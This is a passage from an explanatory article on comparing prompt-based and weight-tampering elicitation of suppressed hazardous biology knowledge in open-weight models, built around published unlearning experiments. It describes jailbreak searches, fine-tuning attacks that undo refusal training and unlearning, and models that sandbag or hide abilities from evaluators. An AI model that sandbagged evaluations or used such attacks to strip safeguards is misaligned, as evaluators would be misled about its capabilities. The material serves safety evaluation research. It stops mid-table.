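# Using open-weight models to measure the gap between black-box and white-box elicitation

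## What are black-box and white-box elicitation, and why compare them on open models?

Elicitation means getting a language model to show an ability it has, whether by prompting it, training it further or changing its internals. Safety evaluators use elicitation to test whether a new model could, for instance, give useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Because white-box access includes everything black-box access allows, in principle it cannot reveal less. To measure how much more it reveals, researchers use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

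### What a failed search for prompts shows

Suppose an evaluator tries a thousand prompts in the hope of getting a hazardous procedure out of a model, and every attempt fails. The result covers those thousand prompts. Write s(x) for how hazardous the model's answer to prompt x is, T for the set of prompts the evaluator tried, and X for the set of all possible prompts. Then

max s(x) over T ≤ max s(x) over X.

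The evaluator wants to know the worst behaviour a model is capable of, but can measure only the worst behaviour found in testing. More testing can uncover worse behaviour, but the evaluator can't determine from the results how much worse the model could behave. This is why Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, describe the worst behaviour found in an assessment as only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. Testing every input is infeasible because there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe.

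Testing a random sample of prompts helps only under assumptions. If one prompt in a million from some population triggers the behaviour, a random sample of a thousand misses it about 99.9% of the time, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) is not a random draw from any population of prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the general point that a finite number of queries cannot support a guarantee about a black-box system unless the auditor assumes something more about it.

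Prompts can also miss an ability when no safeguard is hiding it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who wrote that way would have underestimated the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to run black-box tests, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice and the tests work regardless of what is inside the system. That seems right for questions about ordinary use. But the results only show how the system responds to the inputs the auditor sent, and an attacker will send different ones.

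### Weights, training and suppression

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network, and training repeatedly adjusts them using examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). One model can have several sets of weights, including those from pre-training, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned versions, according to the *Glossary* published by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they change with each prompt while the weights stay the same.

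A gradient measures whether a chosen score would rise or fall, and how steeply, if a number in the model increased slightly. In training, that score is usually a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and each training step moves every trainable weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can also use gradients to choose which words of a prompt to replace.

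Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data. It can change all the weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less memory and compute. LoRA leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the adapter has rank 10, B and A together hold 20,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in W.

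Developers use fine-tuning to suppress abilities as well as to add them. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without trying to remove the underlying knowledge. Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge while leaving the model's other abilities intact, but it is doubtful that it succeeds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a review of the field, reports that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone the best methods of both kinds. This is the main reason to suspect that a suppressed model's low score is weak evidence of what its weights contain.

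### Levels of access, and kinds of attack

The usual division has three levels, with grey-box access covering everything between the extremes.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Tests this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Question sets, hand-written attacks, automated prompt searches that need no gradients, prompts carried over from another model |
| Grey-box | Use some internal information, such as token probabilities, or fine-tune through the provider's service | The above, plus prompt searches guided by probabilities and fine-tuning within the provider's limits |
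| White-box | Read and change weights, activations and gradients | The above, plus gradient-guided prompt searches, edits to activations, and fine-tuning of any kind |

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning counts as white-box access. Casper and colleagues (2024) counted it as white-box. They also proposed a category of "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any procedure on a model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists unfiltered fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and places writing one's own loss function only under white-box access. However, the paper's short definition of white-box access includes the ability to fine-tune.

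People disagree about how to classify a provider's fine-tuning service because it changes the weights without showing them to the customer. The provider can also screen the training data and restrict the training method, which nobody can do to a person training a downloaded copy. These differences are a good reason to class the service as grey-box and the downloaded copy as white-box, and to check which kind of access the evaluator had when reading a published result.

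Black-box access also varies in strength. Charnock and colleagues use the term to include the right to query a version of the model without harmlessness training, or with its input and output filters switched off. An outside evaluator with this access still only sends text, but learns much more than a member of the public could.

The kind of attack is separate from the access needed to find it. An input-space attack changes only the text the model receives, while a tampering attack alters the model's weights or activations. (Bengio and colleagues' glossary uses "tampering" differently, to mean secret interference with a system during its development.) Finding some input-space attacks takes white-box access, because an algorithm uses an open model's gradients to assemble a string of text that breaks the model's refusals. Che and colleagues class these as input-space attacks, which makes sense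 because anyone can paste the finished string into a chat window. The string may also work on a different model. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were strings that researchers had found on an open one. So when researchers compare prompts with tampering on an open model, the prompts can include some that an evaluator with only black-box access would have struggled to discover. This makes the prompts a stronger baseline for tampering than the labels "black-box" and "white-box" suggest.

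### Exhibiting an ability, possessing it, hiding it

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out, and the outputs alone may not show which. Greenblatt and colleagues informally define three terms for separating these cases. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where a reasonable prompt does not itself supply the ability. In their example, translating single French words into English, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French-English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from a given party if some prompt elicits it but that party does not know any such prompt.

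Since "possesses" means that some suitable prompt exists, showing that a model does not possess an ability would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, which is the lower-bound problem again. Whether an ability is hidden also depends on who is looking for it, since an attacker can happen on the right phrasing when the evaluator has not.

As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, the definition also doesn't cover abilities that no prompt brings out but that a little fine-tuning would. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to get these abilities, but someone who can only send prompts can't. A gain after fine-tuning doesn't by itself prove that the original model had the ability, because the training may have taught it.

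A model's abilities can be hidden for reasons other than its developer's safety training. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that a laboratory might conceal a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen concealed its cars' emissions. Another possibility is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its capabilities on an evaluation.

### Why open weights make the comparison possible

If one team attacks model A with prompts and another fine-tunes model B, the difference between their results reflects both the type of access and the differences between the models. With an open-weight model, the same team can run every kind of attack from the same starting weights. It can also be sure that it is testing the model itself. A commercial product often adds filters to its model, and in 2024 Casper and colleagues pointed out that a black-box evaluator cannot study those filters separately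 from the model. A downloaded copy also stays the same, while a provider may update or withdraw a hosted model halfway through a study.

Open weights also let researchers suppress a model's ability themselves, so they know what ability is hidden. Che and colleagues did this with unlearning, starting from an ordinary open model whose original score they could measure. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models by training a strong model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In their coding task, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to reproduce the poor answers of one with 1 billion. An evaluator without the password sees only the poor answers, but the researchers can use the password to measure the hidden ability and then calculate how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

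*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) defines the *topline* as a model's accuracy when it answers honestly, the suppressed level as its accuracy when it does not, and the gap as the difference between the two. This gap is between two states of one model, not between two kinds of access. In one of the paper's models, the topline was 0.85 and the suppressed level was 0.04.

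Artificial locks give researchers a known answer but make tests less realistic. Greenblatt and colleagues chose them because only a few natural elicitation failures are known. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes models prompted to underperform, whose weights are unchanged, from models trained to underperform. An attack that overcomes a prompted lock may do nothing against a trained one. Le and colleagues concede that a hand-built switch between honest and poor answers almost guarantees a simple internal difference for their method to find, so they added a model that had learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to underperform whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation.

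The third advantage is that other people can repeat the work and sometimes overturn it. In a 2025 benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues reported that steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, failed to recover hidden abilities. Le and colleagues downloaded its password-locked models and instead set the activations, along one direction, to the value they take when the model answers honestly. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B. If the models had been closed, the original finding might have gone unchallenged. Che and colleagues likewise released 64 of their unlearned models for others to attack. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that without the training data and code, the weights do not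 allow anyone to reproduce a model's training from start to finish.

### Two reasons to tamper

Tampering tests serve two purposes, and evidence that suffices for one may not suffice for the other. One purpose is to measure what somebody who holds the weights could do. This applies to open-weight models, to models that might be stolen, and to some extent to closed models with a fine-tuning service. The test measures this directly, because the evaluator does what an attacker would do. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Yet they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. However, Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing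 power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

The other purpose is to learn about prompts that nobody has tried yet, which would matter for closed models as well. Che and colleagues justify this use by analogy with safety engineering, where builders design a structure to withstand several times its expected load. They reason that if an attacker who can rewrite a model's weights fails to recover its suppressed knowledge, an attacker who can only write text should fail too.

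The analogy is helpful but imperfect. Overloading a floor applies more of the force it bears every day, so an engineer can say by what factor the test exceeds normal use. Fine-tuning is a different kind of stress from a clever prompt, and no calculation shows that it must be the greater one. A successful fine-tuning attack also harms nobody if the public can only send the model text. It becomes evidence about prompts if models that are vulnerable to tampering also tend to be vulnerable to new prompts, or if tampering reliably elicits at least as much as prompts do. Researchers cannot check either claim against attacks that do not exist yet, but they can set some known attacks aside, make their estimate without them, and then compare it with how those attacks perform.

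## How is the gap between access levels measured?

Researchers fix one model and one task and record four scores: the model's score before anyone suppresses the ability, its score after suppression, its score under the best input-space attack, and its score under the best tampering attack. Both kinds of attack start from the suppressed model. The access gap is the difference between the last two scores:

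access gap = best tampering score − best input-space score.

The recovered fraction expresses how much of the lost performance a given attack brings back:

recovered fraction = (score after attack − suppressed score) / (original score − suppressed score).

The recovered fraction is 0 for an attack that achieves nothing and 1 for one that restores the original score. The access gap depends on how much ability the suppression hid. A gap of 0.10 is most of the loss if suppression lowered the score by 0.12, but a fifth of it if suppression lowered the score by 0.50. The recovered fraction corrects for this by dividing by the loss, but it becomes erratic when suppression did little, because the loss is then close to zero.

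### A worked example

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They tested for hazardous knowledge using WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions that researchers use as a proxy for it. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 0.25. One unlearning method they tried, representation rerouting, trains a model so that text on the unwanted topic produces activations unrelated to the ones it produced before.

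| State of the model | WMDP-Bio score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 |
| After representation rerouting | 0.26 |
| After rerouting, under the best input-space attack | 0.28 |
| After rerouting, under the best tampering attack | 0.66 |

The access gap is the score with tampering minus the score with prompts, or 0.66 − 0.28 = 0.38. Rerouting lowered the score by 0.44. Prompts restored 0.02 of that, a recovered fraction of about 5%, and tampering restored 0.40, or about 91%. An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have concluded that the unlearning had worked almost perfectly.

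The 5% is uncertain, partly because the published scores have only two decimals. The gain from prompts could be from 0.01 to 0.03, or roughly 2% to 7% of the loss. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 0.26 is also about 0.014. If five useless attacks had independent errors of that size, picking the highest score would still show a gain of about 0.016 over their average. So prompts may have recovered nothing. The gain from tampering is far too large for these errors to matter.

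Che and colleagues also attacked the original model, with nothing suppressed. Prompts raised its score from 0.70 to 0.75 and tampering raised it only to 0.71, so the access gap is −0.04. The gap can be negative because it compares two families of attack. White-box access still cannot reveal less than black-box access, because an evaluator who has the weights can also use prompts and keep the higher score. The result shows that tampering is not always the stronger attack. It also shows that the original model could score higher than 0.70. With 0.75 as the original score, tampering recovers 0.40 out of 0.49, or 82% instead of 91%.

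Other papers measure recovery on a different scale. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining both models is sensible because any general benefit of the extra training then raises both scores, but the ratio gives credit for guessing. If the original model scores 0.70 on four-option questions, a model that has forgotten everything still gets 0.25/0.70, or 36%. The paper reports that retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. With an original score of 0.70 and a suppressed score of 0.25, a ratio of 88% would be a recovered fraction of about 81%, so this figure is not comparable with the 91% for the rerouted model.

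### Three baselines behind published gaps

Papers also differ in which two scores they subtract. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model as released with the same model after its safeguards are removed. The safeguards are removed by fine-tuning or by refusal ablation, which removes the internal direction associated with refusing and needs no training. Each version's score is its accuracy on WMDP multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with, and the safety gap is the difference between the two scores. In the Llama 3 family, the released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests and the modified ones with up to 95%, while accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all of the gap came from compliance.

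The released model's low score in this comparison comes from direct requests, with no jailbreak attempts. The safety gap therefore includes everything a competent jailbreaker could have obtained with text alone. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much harm the safeguards prevent, but it overstates what the weights add for someone who already knows how to write jailbreaks.

Greenblatt and colleagues compare the performance of password-locked models with and without the password. This difference is measured without any attack and is the denominator of the recovered fraction.

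The table shows all three baselines applied to the rerouted model, using its original score in place of performance with a password. The last column shows what the results would be if someone had found a prompt that reached 0.60.

| Baseline | Subtraction | Actual result | If prompts had reached 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model against stripped model | Best tampering − suppressed | 0.40 | 0.40 |
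| Best prompt against best tampering | Best tampering − best input-space | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| With password against without | Original − suppressed | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The three gaps are close for the real model only because prompts barely worked on it. In the imagined case, someone with the weights could do little more than someone with a good prompt, yet two of the three gaps would be as large as before. The access gap compares the best prompt with the best tampering because only that comparison measures what being able to change the model adds. If one paper reports a gap of 0.40 and another reports 0.06, readers can't tell whether the models differ until they check the baselines.

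### Input-space attacks that need the weights

Some input-space attacks need the model's weights, so even the access gap does not quite compare black-box with white-box access. Of the five input-space attacks Che and colleagues used, two, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) and AutoPrompt, need white-box access because they use gradients to build a string of tokens. At each step, the algorithm uses the gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score, runs the model on the promising candidates and keeps the best one.

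A third attack, BEAST, picks tokens using the probabilities the model assigns to them, which requires grey-box access. The remaining two need only the model's inputs and outputs. One, adapted from a method called PAIR, uses a second language model to propose text and revise it based on the resulting score. The other is a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

GCG and AutoPrompt were the two most effective of the five attacks. A black-box evaluator with only the target model to work from could not have used either, and the best score from the other three attacks cannot be higher than the best score from all five. An access gap measured against all five can therefore understate the gap that such an evaluator faces.

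The understatement is tiny for the rerouted model. A black-box evaluator can score 0.26 by asking the questions plainly, so their best score is between 0.26 and 0.28, and their gap is between 0.38 and 0.40. The understatement could be large for a model that is easy to break with gradient-guided strings but hard to break with hand-written prompts.

The comparison can also understate what outsiders can do. They can reuse strings that somebody else found on an open model, and they can hold long conversations with the target, whereas the attacks tested here used a single message. The simplest remedy is to report the best input-space score separately for attacks that used gradients, attacks that used token probabilities and attacks that used only text.

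### How much effort goes into each side

Both scores in the access gap are the best that somebody has found so far, so each is a lower bound on what is possible. The error in the gap depends on how much each side missed:

true gap − measured gap = (tampering score still unfound) − (input-space score still unfound).

More work on tampering can only widen the measured gap, and more work on prompts can only narrow it. The size of the gap may therefore depend more on where the researchers spent their time than on the model.

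Che and colleagues tested five input-space attacks and six tampering attacks, but their comparison may favor tampering. They ran fine-tuning in nine configurations, while for the gradient-guided prompt searches they report the mean over runs unless they state otherwise. If their best scores follow that rule, they took the maximum over several tampering results but only an average for the strongest prompt attacks. They also left out two other kinds of prompt attack, one that fills the prompt with many examples and one that translates the request, but this does not change the best score because they had found that both consistently failed.

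Repeating an attack can matter as much as adding a new one. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-examined TAR, an unlearning method designed to withstand fine-tuning. TAR's developers had reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that a third recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times with different random seeds. The best run of each attack brought WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60%, close to the original model's. The developers' figures fell within the range of these runs, so a single run could plausibly have produced them.

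Averaging can hide a failure in the same way. TAR's developers had reported a mean over 28 attacks. Only two of these used low-rank adaptation, and both succeeded. Qi and colleagues argue that worst-case results matter more for security because an attacker needs only one attack that works. A comparison between access levels has to use the same rule for both. Taking the best of five fine-tuning attempts but running only one prompt search would widen the measured gap even if the two attacks were equally good.

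The suppressed model's score also depends on how the questions are asked and scored. Qi and colleagues tested an earlier version of the TAR model that scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format. They put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another language model identify the answers in its full replies. Accuracy rose above 45%. The standard method uses only the answer letter that the model rates most likely as its first word, but this model mostly replied in sentences. A black-box evaluator could have made the same change. If a study scores its suppressed model in a format that the model handles badly, and fine-tuning happens to fix that problem, part of the apparent access gap comes from formatting rather than hidden knowledge.

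Tampering had no advantage in computing power in the main experiment. Che and colleagues count 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) and 10 to 50 backward passes (which compute gradients) for a GCG search, compared with 1 to 16 of each for fine-tuning. (Their list of settings includes some fine-tuning runs of up to 50 steps, which hardly changes the comparison.) The passes handled different amounts of text, so these counts are only a rough guide to the computing power used. But an evaluator who wanted to equalise computing power would have to give fine-tuning far more of it, which could only widen the gap.

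Tuning is harder to equalise. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used 40 trials to tune the settings of each fine-tuning attack on each model. It did not tune an attack that adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt inside the model, because one run used seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. This attack was comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it's unclear how much of that reflects the lack of tuning. The amount of training data also matters. In a side experiment on one Llama model, a much larger set of harmful examples raised the best result from about 0.63 to about 0.7 on StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores from 0 to 1 how fully a response complies with a harmful request. A study that tunes its tampering attacks this thoroughly but uses off-the-shelf jailbreaks is likely to overstate the access gap.

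The right budget depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone estimating what a hobbyist could do with a downloaded model should limit cost and skill. For an estimate of the worst a model could do, it makes more sense to keep improving both black-box and white-box elicitation until further effort stops helping, and to report how much effort that took.

### Attacks that force an answer

An algorithm can raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test without eliciting any knowledge. Suppose it searches for a string that makes the model answer a biology question correctly, and the correct answer is C. It may find a string that makes the model print "C" whatever the question is. By finding a new string for each question, an attacker could get a perfect score from a model with no knowledge of biology.

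Che and colleagues required every attack to be universal, so that the same string or the same change to the model had to work across all the questions. This kept an attack from scoring well by forcing the correct letter on each question. Since the correct letter varies, a string that always forces "C" scores about 25%. They also gave the BEAST search only the questions, without the answer options, in case the options leaked into the string it was building.

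This precaution, which requires one attack to work for every question, handicaps prompts more than tampering. Fine-tuning meets the requirement automatically, because the same fine-tuned model answers every question. PAIR normally rewrites the whole prompt for each request, so Che and colleagues had to adapt it to search for a single suffix that works for all of them. A real attacker with a particular question would tailor the prompt to it. Some of the measured gap may come from this handicap, although the prompts had so little effect on the rerouted model that tailoring them seems unlikely to have made a large difference there. Open-ended requests leave more room for tailored prompts, because a string that gets the model to comply does not also supply the content of the answer.

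### A limit on lost ability

Fine-tuning can damage a model while removing its safeguards. This is a particular problem for scores like StrongREJECT, which reflect whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is, because a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Hossain and colleagues show that a search for attack settings that ignores this problem can select a badly damaged model. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the fine-tuning run with the highest StrongREJECT score cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, since each question has ten options. A model in that state may comply with any request, but its answers are probably of little use.

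Hossain and colleagues discard every trial that lowers MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than 10% relative to the untampered model, and take the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. For Qwen3-8B, this means a trial must keep an accuracy of at least about 53%. The measurement is slightly noisy because they used only 560 of the test's questions to save computing time. With that many questions, an accuracy near 59% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a trial near the threshold can pass or fail by chance. The 10% limit is also a judgement. When they relaxed it to 20%, measured harmfulness rose further, so a published score means little unless the limit is reported with it.

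The choice of general test also matters. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning left multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP largely intact but typically lowered another language model's ratings of the answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Refusal ablation left those answers about as good as before. Hossain and colleagues compared MMLU-Pro, the test they chose, with tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions, and their results make it a fair but incomplete stand-in for them. When tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, its score on each of the other four also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

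A cap matters less when the target score itself measures knowledge. If fine-tuning badly damaged a model's general abilities, its WMDP-Bio accuracy would fall too, and the attack would look weak. Jailbreak prompts should get the same check as tampering, since a contorted prompt can also make a model's answers worse.

The damage that suppression does to a model's general ability also needs a limit. A developer can bring WMDP-Bio accuracy down to chance by ruining the model, and an attack that raises the score again may only be restoring the model's ability to answer questions at all. One of Che and colleagues' unlearned models scored 0.25 on WMDP-Bio, but its score on a test of written answers had fallen from 0.78 to 0.13. Deeb and Roger's main results include only unlearning that reduces the model's accuracy on material it should keep by at most 5%. Che and colleagues set no such cut-off,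 but they subtract lost general ability when they score each unlearning method. The rerouted model still scored 0.76 on written answers, down from 0.78, so its access gap of 0.38 is unlikely to come from repairing a broken model.

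## How much more did tampering reveal than prompting in the main experiment?

The rerouted model in the worked example is one of 65 models that Che and colleagues attacked. Six of their eight unlearning methods left the model able to write normally. For those six methods, the models scored between 0.23 and 0.38 higher on WMDP-Bio under the best tampering attack than under the best prompt.

All 65 models began as copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers ran each of the eight methods once and saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each run, which gave them 64 models with the knowledge suppressed to different degrees. TAR's developers had already published the 65th model. Each training run used 1,600 passages of hazardous biology as material to forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as material to keep.

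### Eight ways to suppress the same knowledge

Two of the methods work on the model's outputs. GradDiff (gradient difference) raises the loss on the material to forget while keeping it low on the material to keep, so the model gets worse specifically at predicting hazardous text. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to write about the hazardous topic as someone who knows nothing about it would.

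Four methods work on activations. RMU (random misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the activations that hazardous text produces and preserves those that harmless text produces. RMU+LAT also perturbs the activations during training to bring the hazardous knowledge back, so that the model learns to suppress it despite the perturbations. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, and representation rerouting makes them unrelated to their original values.

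TAR is the method designed to withstand fine-tuning. At each training step, it fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. K-FADE, which early versions of the paper call PB&J, looks for changes to the model's activations that damage performance most on the material to forget and least elsewhere. According to *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), the method finds these changes with little computation by estimating the curvature of the loss, meaning how its slope changes as the weights change.

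Che and colleagues graded each result with an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25).

A score of 1 means that the model guesses at random on hazardous biology but has lost no general ability. The unmodified model scores 0. Half of the general-ability figure comes from MT-Bench, a test of written answers, and a quarter each from MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice tests. The researchers gave MT-Bench more weight because only that test measures whether the model still writes fluently. For the rerouted model, accuracy on hazardous biology fell by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.01, so its score is 0.43/0.45, or 0.96, the highest of the eight.

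### Eleven attacks

The five input-space attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, the adapted version of PAIR and a hand-written prompt, all described above. For GCG, the researchers also took strings found on one model and tried them on the others.

The six tampering attacks differ in how much of the model they touch:

| Tampering attack | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Embedding-space | The numbers that represent the words of a fixed introductory sentence, before the first layer processes them |
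| Latent-space | The activations for that same sentence at a layer inside the network |
| Pruning | The weights, by deleting those that contribute least to the model's computations |
| Benign fine-tuning | The weights, through a low-rank adapter trained on text unrelated to the suppressed topic |
| LoRA fine-tuning | The weights, through a low-rank adapter trained on biology papers |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, trained on biology papers |

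The embedding-space and latent-space attacks leave the weights unchanged. They resemble prompting, but a prompt can only use tokens in the model's vocabulary, while these attacks can use any numbers within a set distance of the original ones. An ordinary user might prune a downloaded model to save memory, or apply benign fine-tuning to adapt it to a new job, so these changes might bring back suppressed knowledge without anyone intending it.

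Prompting had one advantage over fine-tuning. Che and colleagues used 64 multiple-choice questions held out from the WMDP-Bio test to help develop every attack except the fine-tuning ones, so they could optimize prompts on the kind of question used in the test. They fine-tuned the models on research papers, with no multiple-choice questions, so any score gains from fine-tuning did not come from practice at the test format.

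### The scores

The table lists the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method, sorted by access gap. The unmodified model scores 0.70 on WMDP-Bio and 0.78 on MT-Bench.

| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Best prompt | Best tampering | Access gap | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
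| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| K-FADE | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

On five of the eight models, prompts raised the score by 0.01 or 0.02, which is no more than chance could produce. Tampering raised four of those five to between 0.64 and 0.67. The exception was TAR. It scored 0.29 under prompts, almost the same as the rerouted model (0.28), whose score tampering raised to 0.66. On this evidence, a model that resists prompts may also resist tampering or may fail almost completely under it, and prompt scores don't distinguish the two cases.

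Prompts did better against ELM (a gain of 0.14), RMU+LAT (0.07) and RMU (0.08). ELM's unlearning score is within 0.01 of rerouting's, but prompts recovered about 30% of the lost accuracy from ELM and about 5% from rerouting. Tampering recovered all of ELM's lost accuracy, with a best score of 0.71, the same as those attacks got from the unmodified model.

RMU has the smallest gap of the fluent models because prompts got more out of it than out of most others, and fine-tuning got less, ending 0.13 below the original score. The short training runs may have ended too early, or RMU may have damaged something that a short run can't repair; the scores are consistent with both.

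The order of the middle rows deserves little weight, because rounding and sampling error could change it.

### Two models that could no longer write

The models with the largest and smallest gaps had both lost most of their fluency. They scored 0.13 and 0.12 on MT-Bench, and Che and colleagues read samples of their output and found that both often struggled with basic fluency.

This left TAR with an unlearning score of only 0.09. Its accuracy on hazardous biology fell by 0.42, nearly as much as with rerouting, but its general ability also fell by about 0.38, and written answers alone accounted for 0.33 of that. The difference between the two drops, 0.04, is divided by 0.45 to give the score. TAR's resistance therefore counts for little, because a defence is useful only if the model still works, and TAR came last of the eight on that test.

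The damage alone doesn't seem to explain TAR's resistance, though. GradDiff was damaged to the same extent, and tampering still raised its score from 0.25 to 0.67. Both models also still answered more than half of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 64% for the original, so both could still answer multiple-choice questions. TAR's training does seem to have changed how the model responds to short fine-tuning runs.

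That protection may be limited. In Che and colleagues' version of TAR, the simulated attacker took 16 steps in each round of training, and most of the real attacks took 16 steps or fewer, so the test stayed mostly within the range TAR was trained to resist. According to *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a forum post about models that resist further training, several hundred steps consistently undo TAR. Qi and colleagues, as described above, broke it just by repeating its developers' own attacks with different random seeds.

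The figures for TAR are also slightly inconsistent. Che and colleagues give 8 percentage points as the smallest worst-case rise for any method, which matches TAR's rise from 0.28 to 0.36. Elsewhere they write that one of their nine fine-tuning runs raised TAR's score by more than 10 points. If so, TAR's gap is slightly wider than 0.07, though still by far the narrowest.

GradDiff's gap of 0.40 comes from a model that no developer would release, and a high multiple-choice score after the attack does not show that the model could write a coherent paragraph again. The fairer summary of the experiment leaves out both damaged models, which gives gaps of 0.23 to 0.38, with an average of 0.31.

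### One gradient step

The fine-tuning attacks needed very little training. The shortest updated the model's weights once, using 64 passages, and raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 percentage points on six of the eight methods. The passages came from the non-hazardous half of the biology papers, so the model recovered its score on hazardous questions without reading the material it had been trained to forget.

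For each suppression method that left the model usable, the most effective attack restored more than 30 of the 38 to 46 points that suppression had taken off the model's score. A single step therefore recovered much of what the longer runs did.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found something similar with image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained the classifiers to forget particular examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Fine-tuning the classifiers only on the remaining examples then brought accuracy on the forgotten ones back to nearly 100%. Classifiers trained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. The effect appeared across many unlearning methods, which makes it less likely that Che and colleagues' result is specific to one model.

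The exact amount of tampering is less certain than the published summary suggests. Che and colleagues write that every fine-tuning run used at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples. The appendix to an earlier preprint lists nine runs on the unlearned models, and only five of them fit:

| Runs | Examples | Steps listed |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 64 | 1 to 16 |
| One | 400 | 25 |
| Three | 400 | 50 |

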